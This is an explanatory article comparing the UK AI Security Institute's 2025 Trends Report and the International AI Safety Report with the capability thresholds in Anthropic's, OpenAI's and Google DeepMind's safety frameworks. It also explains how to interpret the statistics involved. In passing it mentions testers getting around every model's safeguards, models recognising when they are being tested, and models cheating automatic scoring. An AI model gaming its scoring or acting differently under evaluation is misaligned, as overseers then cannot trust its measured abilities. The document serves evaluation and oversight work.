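# Official assessments of frontier AI capabilities in 2025, compared with developers' own risk thresholds

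## What the official assessments and the developers' thresholds are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Their developers and some governments test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Two official reports published in 2025 described how far those abilities had come. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (the Trends Report), published in December, pooled two years of the institute's own tests. The International AI Safety Report (the International Report), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed published research. Its first edition came out in January 2025, followed by two shorter updates that autumn and a second edition in February 2026.

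The leading developers had set out in advance how capable a model would have to be before it needed stronger protections. Over the same period, they had to decide whether each major model had reached that point. It is hard to tell whether their decisions fit the official evidence, mostly because the developers and the official assessors seldom measured quite the same thing.

"Frontier" is a relative term, and the models it covers change quickly. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, gives GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples of frontier models. All three came out after October 2025, when the Trends Report's coverage ends.

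An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It might be a set of exam questions with a marking scheme, or a simulated office network that the model has to break into to reach a hidden piece of text. A safeguard is a technical measure that stops users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Developers can train the model to refuse, or run a second program that watches conversations and blocks dangerous answers. A model may know how to culture a virus but refuse to explain it, so an evaluator measuring that knowledge has to get past the refusal or obtain a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

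### The AI Security Institute and its access to models

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), tied the new name to a clearer and more focused remit. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks that AI poses.

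The AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a regulator and cannot approve a model or stop its release. It does not appear to want these powers, since its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they were not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. AISI also has no legal power to compel companies to share anything, including models, and changing that would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

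So AISI's access rests on goodwill and agreements. Beaumont mentions a research partnership between AISI and Google DeepMind, and separately the UK government's broader memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, which all include commitments to work with AISI. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help the developers secure their systems. According to the government's *AI Security Institute – Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI tests models before and after deployment, and the companies use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. Until December 2025, most of those findings stayed within government and the companies concerned, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

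AISI usually gets access through an API, a connection that lets it send requests to a model that stays on the company's own servers. The model is a checkpoint, a version saved at some stage of development. AISI sometimes gets it before public release, and sometimes with different safeguards from the version customers use. Different safeguards can help testers, because refusals make ability harder to measure, but they also mean that the model AISI tests is not always identical to the one the public can buy. AISI often cannot fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples and can draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Its staff give this as one reason their results may understate what models can do.

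In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The interruption did not affect the 2025 results, which AISI had already collected, but it does affect how far anyone can rely on AISI to check those results against newer models.

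Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but would not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) goes further and lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The first is that Britain has no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds. For now, AISI's measurements can therefore be compared only with thresholds that the companies wrote themselves. The MPs also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body and a company disagree about a model's safety.

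### What the Trends Report covers

The Trends Report draws on tests of more than 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI assessed their abilities in chemistry and biology, their cyber skills, and their autonomy, meaning how well they carry out long tasks without human guidance. It also tried to break through the companies' safeguards, looked for early signs of abilities that might help a model escape human control, and studied social effects such as political persuasion and emotional dependence.

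Some tests are question sets that a computer can mark. In others, the model writes a full laboratory protocol or works as an agent, using software tools over many steps. AISI also ran uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people by comparing a group that attempts a task with the model to a group that has only the internet. Each model usually attempted each task ten times. AISI withheld the details of its most hazardous tasks because they could help someone make weapons.

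The main difficulty in checking a developer's claim against AISI's results is that AISI pooled them and named no models or companies. It wanted to show the general trend, not to rank products. This limits some findings more than others. AISI reports that in 2025 it tested the first model able to complete any expert-level cyber task. A developer that had judged its own model to be below a cyber threshold could fairly reply that AISI was referring to another company's model. By contrast, AISI also reports that it found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. That finding applies to every developer whose models were tested, although AISI did not say which models those were.

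The Trends Report mentions, in one sentence of its biology and chemistry section, that the AI Security Institute (AISI) assesses systems against the labs' own risk thresholds, but it includes none of those assessments. AISI has since become more open about naming the models it tests, and in 2026 it published a separate evaluation of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

In its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the government described the findings as results from controlled tests and stated that they were neither a prediction nor an assessment of the risks that AI poses in the real world today. This caveat matters because a developer's threshold usually concerns how much a model would increase the risk of some real harm.

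### The International AI Safety Report

The International Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an Expert Advisory Panel. The panel gives technical feedback, but an independent writing team of more than 30 people controls the text. Bengio is the chair and has final responsibility for the report.

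Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, a group of senior academic advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI staff run the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec AI research institute that Bengio founded, so the two official efforts are less separate than they appear.

The International Report makes no policy recommendations and includes no tests of its own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the February 2026 edition as a synthesis of existing research, so all its figures come from measurements by others, sometimes by developers. The report is broad, and it can discuss particular models and companies by name, which AISI chose not to do in the Trends Report.

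The January 2025 edition was a broad survey for policymakers that covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as dangerous capabilities. It was soon out of date. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) says that in January, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were a recent development with uncertain implications. By October, millions of people were using them every day. The team decided to issue shorter "key updates" between full editions.

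The first key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025) covered capabilities. It attributed the year's gains largely to new training methods applied after a model's initial training, and reported that several developers had released their latest models with extra safeguards as a precaution. The second update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) covered risk management and counted at least 12 companies with a published safety framework, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

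The February 2026 edition covers evidence up to December 2025. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its subject to risks that arise at the frontier and added scenarios up to 2030. They also warned that testing before release had become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

These dates limit any comparison. The Trends Report contains nothing to compare with a developer's conclusion about a model from November 2025. Neither official account covers evidence from 2026, so that evidence can only be used to check them later.

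### What a developer's threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer defines in advance, promising to put stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches it. A threshold might concern the ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or do AI research without people. The International Report calls documents containing such promises Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. The three that matter most for 2025 are the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; the Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; and the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. In each case the company writes the threshold and also makes the threshold conclusion, which is the decision about whether a model has reached it.

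In 2025, assessments often could not establish whether a model had crossed a risk threshold. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, all of which were released with added protections against misuse in biology and related fields. The companies added these safeguards as a precaution because they could neither show that the models were dangerous nor rule it out, so the safeguards are not an admission that the models had crossed a threshold.

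### How to compare the two

Official evidence may support a developer's announced conclusion about one of its models, contradict it, or have no bearing on it. People easily forget the third possibility because a striking result in the same field seems relevant.

In one of its studies, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Some used a frontier model, and others had only the internet. AISI compared how likely each group was to write a workable protocol, without requiring anyone to grow the virus.

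The next item is the wording of the threshold in force when the developer made its decision. A threshold may refer to novices or to trained specialists, and it may count any help or only help that makes a large difference. In the virus example, AISI's result would provide little evidence about a threshold for experts, because the people in the study were not experts.

If the threshold does concern novices, showing that a better protocol increases the danger of a weapon still requires evidence that people with good instructions can carry them out in a laboratory. It also requires accounting for whatever else an attacker would need, such as materials and time. When this connection is only partly established, the official result can support a developer's statement that it cannot rule out the risk, while falling well short of showing that the model had crossed the threshold. A developer that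 claimed to have ruled out the risk would need to justify that claim further.

The last step is to check for errors that could make the score too low or too high. The score may be too low if testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, or if the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. It may be too high if the test questions had leaked into the training data, a problem that Bengio and colleagues raise about public benchmarks. A low score from a hurried test is therefore weak evidence for a developer's claim that its model is safely below the threshold, and a high score on questions the model had already seen is equally weak evidence against it.

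## How to read a capability trend

Readers need to know what an official result measures before they can compare it with a developer's threshold. AISI gives some results in its Trends Report as success rates, others as multiples of an expert's score, and one as a ratio of odds. It also reports the length of the tasks that models can complete and how quickly that length doubles. A figure like "60%" can mean different things a few pages apart, though readers can usually work out which meaning applies with a little arithmetic.

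### Scores relative to experts

AISI put its biology questions to people with PhDs or similar experience, and they scored 38%. It reports the models' scores relative to that baseline. By 2025 the best had reached "+0.6", meaning 60% above the experts' score:

0.38 × 1.6 ≈ 0.61

The best model therefore scored about 61%, 23 percentage points more than the experts. A reader who took 0.6 to mean 60 percentage points would think it scored 98%.

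The chart for this result is also easy to misread, because AISI puts the experts at 1.0 instead of zero. The 2025 result is at 1.6. A model at 0.6 on the chart scored only about 23%, roughly where models stood in 2022.

AISI also asked models for advice on experiments that had gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology version of this test. The best models scored almost 90% higher, which is about 84% (0.44 × 1.9), a gain of some 40 percentage points. In its summary, AISI describes these systems as up to 90% better than human experts at this kind of support. That figure compares marks on a written test, so it does not show that the models are nearly twice as useful as experts in a laboratory.

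Relative scores also depend on how hard the humans found the test. When experts score 38%, a perfect model would reach 2.6 on AISI's scale. On one of AISI's image-based tests, the experts scored 64%, so a perfect model could reach only 1.56. It would score slightly lower on this scale than the model that got 61% of the biology questions right. A relative score above 1.0 shows that a model outscored this group of experts on this set of questions, but comparing results across two tests requires converting both scores back to percentages.

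AISI sometimes doesn't make clear whether an increase is relative or in percentage points. On SWE-bench, a public set of software problems, it found that the best scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps) brought "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". If the basic agent had solved 30% of the problems, that could mean a rise to nearly 42% (a relative increase) or to nearly 70% (an increase in percentage points). AISI is clearer about its cyber tests, where it writes that better scaffolding added nearly 10 percentage points.

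### Odds ratios

In AISI's study of people writing a virus-recovery protocol, the odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people who had a model as for people who had only the internet. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, a 20% chance of success gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

AISI gives this ratio without the internet group's success rate, so converting it into percentages requires an assumption. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175 for the group with the model, which is a success rate of 1.175 ÷ 2.175, or 54%. If half of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1, and the success rate of the group with the model would have been 4.7 ÷ 5.7, or 82%.

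AISI also gives a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9 for the ratio. The table below applies both ends of that interval. The success rates in the first column are illustrative and do not come from the study.

| Assumed success with the internet alone | With a model, if the odds ratio is 2.8 | If it is 4.7 | If it is 7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| 20% | 41% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 74% | 82% | 89% |
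| 80% | 92% | 95% | 97% |

"4.7 times the odds" means roughly "4.7 times as likely" only when success is rare, as in the first row. At a base rate of 50%, this common reading would imply an impossible success rate of 235%.

The whole interval lies above 1, so the study is good evidence that the model helped people write protocols. It does not show whether they went from hardly ever succeeding to occasionally succeeding, or from usually to almost always. That difference matters a lot when deciding whether a model gives novices an ability they previously lacked.

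### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method, and AISI adopted it for its cyber tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) first described it.

They assembled 170 software and research tasks. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest took many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded. AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

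p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (ln h − ln t)))

p is the chance of success and t is the time a person takes. The fit gives each agent its own h and β. β controls how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 minutes to 20 is the same step as going from 10 hours to 20.

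The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. With these values, the formula gives a β of about 0.82, and the curve predicts success on about 69% of one-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks.

One person can therefore say that a model manages tasks of nearly three hours and another that it manages half an hour, and both can be right. The two official reports also seem to use different standards. AISI's cyber horizon of over an hour uses the 50% standard. Bengio and colleagues write that coding agents can "reliably" complete some tasks of about half an hour, which is close to METR's 80% figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and for GPT-5 (26 minutes), so they probably meant the stricter standard. Their shorter figure is not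 evidence of weaker models.

The 80% horizon adds less information than it seems to. One of the method's main authors pointed out (METR, 2026) that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit its top and bottom separately. As a result, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an AI can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may also succeed much more or less than half the time on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results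 on the rest.

The people whose completion times the method relies on were also new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues tested real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" might therefore take much less time for someone who knows the project. The horizon can also vary with the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks.

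Time horizons are imprecise even for the kinds of tasks used to measure them. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger and partly revised set of tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. AISI relied on expert estimates for its cyber tasks. A time horizon can distinguish a ten-minute model from a two-hour one, but a developer could not sensibly base a safety decision on the difference between two hours and three.

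### Doubling times

AISI opens its Trends Report by saying that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. This refers to the length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time, not to success rates, since a model that already solves 60% of a test cannot double its score.

A doubling time is easy to check by working backwards. AISI puts the cyber horizon at over an hour in mid-2025 and at less than ten minutes in early 2023, which is 28 to 30 months earlier. At eight months each, that makes 3.5 to 3.75 doublings. Starting from one hour:

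60 ÷ 2^3.5 ≈ 5.3 minutes

60 ÷ 2^3.75 ≈ 4.5 minutes

Four or five minutes is less than ten, so AISI's figures are consistent. But this is a loose check, because a doubling time of 11 months would give about nine minutes over the longer period, which is also less than ten.

AISI calls its eight-month doubling time "an estimated upper bound", which means the real doubling time may be shorter and progress therefore faster. Readers can easily mistake the bound for a limit on how fast models are improving.

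For METR's software tasks, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons, plotted against release dates, and found a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240). They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon because some errors don't affect it. If people needed twice as long for every task as the researchers thought, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with the length of the task would distort the slope, however, and METR has few human timings for its longest tasks.

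The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its task set, its doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over a year, that raises growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold, and the gap widens the further the trend is extended.

Successive doublings of the time horizon may also not represent equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They fitted a flexible curve to the relationship between task difficulty and the logarithm of human completion time, instead of assuming a straight line. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range that took people longer were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

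Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's measurements. But between 2023 and 2025, AISI's cyber horizon crossed much of the range where they found the flat stretch. If cyber tasks have the same flat stretch, which they may not, some of the early doublings represented less progress than the later ones.

### Best-so-far lines

Many of AISI's charts include a stepped line showing the best score so far. If four models released one after another score 40%, 35%, 50% and 45%, the line goes 40%, 40%, 50%, 50%. The line can never fall, so a steady climb is not evidence that each release was better than the last. A flat stretch only means that no newer model tested beat the record. Any particular developer's model may have scored well below the line.

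Selecting the best results also favours agents that got lucky. METR once built a "composite" agent by taking the best result any agent had achieved on each task. The composite's 50% horizon was about ten hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR described the figure as significantly biased upward. AISI's trend lines should be far less biased, because they follow whole models rather than the best result on each task. Luck can still affect which model leads when the top scores are close.

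AISI plots each model at its original release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later version. If the later version was more capable, the early part of the line is too high and the improvement since then looks smaller than it was.

### Repeated attempts and error bars

A model that succeeded in three of its ten attempts at a task scored 0.3 on it, and AISI then averaged the scores across tasks. The average estimates how often a single attempt succeeds.

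Attackers can try more than once, but repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent, so retrying helps less than it would if they were. With an independent 30% chance each time, at least one of ten attempts would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were unanimous, all successes or all failures, where independence would have predicted about 60%. An average of 30% could come from a model that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, in which case retrying would not help an attacker.

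This is why AISI calculates its error bars across tasks and not across attempts. It takes the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates, which measures how far they spread around their average, and divides it by the square root of the number of tasks. Imagine a test with nine tasks. A model always solves three of them, solves three half the time, and never solves the last three. Its average is 50%. The standard deviation of the nine rates is about 0.43, and the standard error is:

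0.43 ÷ √9 ≈ 0.14

The score is 50%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Treating the 90 attempts as independent would understate that error, putting it at only about 5 points. Giving the model a hundred attempts per task would hardly reduce the 14 points, because the main uncertainty is whether another nine tasks would have been easier or harder.

AISI's biology set has more than 280 questions, so its standard error is at most about 3 percentage points. Its chart of self-replication abilities uses only 11 tasks, so the standard error there could be as high as about 15 points. An error bar usually shows one standard error either side of the score, and a rough 95% range is about twice as wide. In the nine-task example, another model that scored 60% would not clearly be better. Because both models attempt the same tasks, comparing their results task by task could still reveal a real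 difference that the separate error bars don't show.

AISI's formula treats tasks as independent. If several tasks are variations on one problem, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Kwa and colleagues allow for this by repeatedly resampling families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and recalculating the result each time. Neither method can correct for a broken task or a poor scaffold, which would shift the score.

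### Answers marked by a language model

A computer can easily check whether an agent has found a hidden piece of text. Judging a laboratory protocol takes more discretion, and AISI has two language models score each one from 1 to 10 against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would not work.

An average on such a scale can hide how many protocols pass. If a model writes ten protocols, and five score 8 and five score 3, the average of 5.5 is above the line even though half of the protocols are useless. Another model could have the same average with five protocols at 5 and five at 6, all of which pass. A protocol that scores 8 is also not twice as feasible as one that scores 4, because only the first is above the line.

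Graders also make mistakes. The usual check is to have experts mark a sample of the same answers and see how often they agree with the grader, but high agreement can be misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 protocols are feasible, and a grader passes all 10 but also passes 9 of the 90 infeasible ones. It agrees with the experts 91% of the time, but it reports a feasibility rate of 19%, almost double the true rate. A reader should ask how often the grader passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones.

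AISI tested some of the protocols in a real laboratory, which is a better check than expert opinion, and found that they could work. This is strong evidence about those protocols, and it makes the pass mark more believable. The Trends Report does not state how many protocols AISI tested or how it chose them, so the graders' error rate remains unknown. AISI describes checking the graders as a significant focus of its work and has published a statistical framework for doing so.

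Scoring by ordinary software has problems too, because a model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR looks for this kind of cheating and counts it as failure. Counting it as success would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Honest solutions can also pass an automatic test and still be poor work. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it relied on an automatic score. A high automatic score is therefore better evidence that a model can meet the test's criteria than that its work is usable.

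## How to read a developer's threshold conclusion

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds differently enough that the same test result could lead them to different conclusions. All three also revised the documents that define them during 2025, so a reader needs to know which version applied when a company reached its conclusion.

### The three frameworks in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) pairs each capability threshold with a set of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard. In May 2025 Anthropic still described ASL-2 as the standard for all its models. ASL-2 includes training models to refuse harmful requests and enough security to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 adds several layers of defence against misuse, and security meant to keep criminals and terrorist groups from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make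 up a trained model. Since October 2024 the ASL labels have referred only to protections, so an "ASL-3 model" has ASL-3 protections, whether or not anyone has shown it to be dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide together which standard applies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, while a model at Critical could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which senior management can reject.

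Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It sets each one by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need. Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 4 February 2025 and replaced it with version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. Both versions include "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold. Google DeepMind sets this threshold low enough to show when a model may reach a CCL before the next round of tests.

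The table paraphrases the thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, first level | CBRN-3: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Until September: significant help with scientific protocols for a low-resourced actor, substantially raising the ability to cause mass casualties. From September: uplift for low- to medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm at severe scale |
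| Biological and chemical, higher level | CBRN-4: substantial uplift for a moderately resourced state programme | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without people | No formal threshold |
| Cyber, first level | No formal threshold, only ongoing assessment | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Until September, two levels: drastically cheaper attacks on weakly defended organisations; high-impact attacks at a tenth of the cost or less. From September: enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
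| Cyber, higher level | No formal threshold | Critical: develops working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | No formal threshold |
| AI research, first level | AI R&D-4: fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Until September: can accelerate AI progress substantially (for example, to twice the 2020–2024 rate), or has done so. From September: has already accelerated progress substantially from historical rates |
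| AI research, higher level | AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerates the growth of effective training compute | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Until September: fully automates AI research and development at a competitive cost. From September: fully automates any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable cost |

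Empty cells in the table are easy to misread. Anthropic had not set a formal cyber threshold in 2025, so no cyber score could have put a Claude model over one. Anthropic promised to test cyber abilities and consult experts, but said the right threshold was unclear, partly because the same abilities might help defenders. An announcement that a Claude model had crossed no threshold was therefore not evidence that its cyber abilities were modest.

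The companies' first biology thresholds look alike, but each company measures a model's help against a different baseline. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic compares it with the online resources of 2023, and assumes attackers who have money and up to a year but no specialist expertise. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. AISI's virus-protocol study used another baseline, people using only the internet. If the internet has become more useful to attackers since 2021, a study like AISI's would understate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

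The choice between "and" and "or" can also affect whether a model meets a threshold. Anthropic's summary defines CBRN-3 as help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the detailed appendix uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying". A model that helped greatly with production but not with deployment would meet the appendix's definition but arguably not the summary's.

The AI research thresholds are mostly about a company's rate of progress. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms and training methods, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observes or projects two years of such growth in a single year. That would be a 1,225-fold increase (35²), which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000.

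### What changed by December 2026

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision makes comparing results across that year most difficult. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had sharpened its definitions to pick out the threats that need the strictest handling. But the new wording gives outsiders fewer specific criteria to check. The revision removed the tenfold cost reduction from the cyber threshold and the doubling of progress from the AI research threshold. The research threshold had also covered models that *can* accelerate progress, and now covers only those that have done so. A model could therefore have met the old definition but not the new one without any change in its abilities.

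In April 2026 Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The new version kept the wording of the CBRN, cyber and AI research CCLs but added Tracked Capability Levels for less extreme risks, including CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". It also raised the recommended security for models that reach a misuse CCL.

Anthropic rewrote its policy more thoroughly. GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite built around published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it.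 The ASL Standards, which organised the 2025 policy, are covered only in an appendix of notes in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest in December.

Anthropic's AI research threshold also changed. It now concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and Anthropic specified in April 2026 that this does not mean doubling researchers' productivity. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic determined it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. One day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two don't conflict, because the determination concerned the company's overall progress and the assessment concerned one model. But a reader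 who saw only one of them could easily misjudge whether the threshold had been met.

OpenAI substantially revised its framework in April 2025. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, moved persuasion outside the framework, and made AI self-improvement a category of its own. It also wrote that it expected to revise the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

### Four forms of conclusion

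If Anthropic concluded that a model had reached a threshold, its 2025 policy required it to apply the matching protections. CBRN-3 required both parts of ASL-3: defences against misuse and security for the model's weights. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or, where security was the problem, delete the weights.

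OpenAI requires protections against misuse before it releases a model that is High in biology or cyber. For a model that is High only in self-improvement, it requires only security controls. If a model reaches Critical, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an appropriate level, before it releases a model that has reached a CCL. It recommends a level of security for each CCL, but may accept less if other companies protect similar models no better.

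Anthropic and OpenAI also reserved the right to relax their requirements if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would do so only if it confirmed the release, judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledged the change, and stayed more protective than the competitor.

A developer that concludes a model has *not* reached a threshold can keep its ordinary protections. The amount of evidence behind this conclusion varies. Anthropic had to write a report making a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is below High if its scores on automated tests stay under levels that OpenAI chose in advance. Some releases involve no new conclusion. Anthropic, for example, required a full assessment only for models that were notably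 more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, or after six months of improvements in training and prompting methods.

A developer that says it *cannot rule out* that a model has passed a threshold is describing the state of its evidence. Anthropic promised to apply the same protections in this case as if the model had passed the threshold. It also warned that there might be a long period in which it could not exclude the risk even though models were "not demonstrably close" to a threshold. OpenAI's framework has no separate "cannot rule out" outcome, but its advisory group can ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or outside testing, and the company can treat a model as High as a precaution, as it did several times in 2025.

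An *alert* is the weakest of these findings. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company has to assess how close the model is to the CCL and prepare a response. If the model is far from the CCL, the response may be just more testing. Since April 2026, it may also include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the old test has become too easy, but then a later model could get the same score without setting off an alert. Similarly, a score above the chosen level on OpenAI's automated tests means only that the model *may* have reached High or Critical.

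### The rule-out argument

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Developers use proxy tests instead, such as questions about laboratory problems, and a developer that concludes "not reached" from such tests relies on an argument like this:

1. Anyone able to cause the harm with the model's help would need it to score at least X on the proxy test.
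2. The model scores below X, even after testers have done everything they can to bring out its full ability.
3. Therefore the model has not reached the threshold.

If the argument's two premises are true, its conclusion must be too. Anthropic used a version of this argument for AI research. A model that could replace a junior researcher would surely be able to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic therefore accepted failure on those tasks as enough to rule out both of its AI research thresholds.

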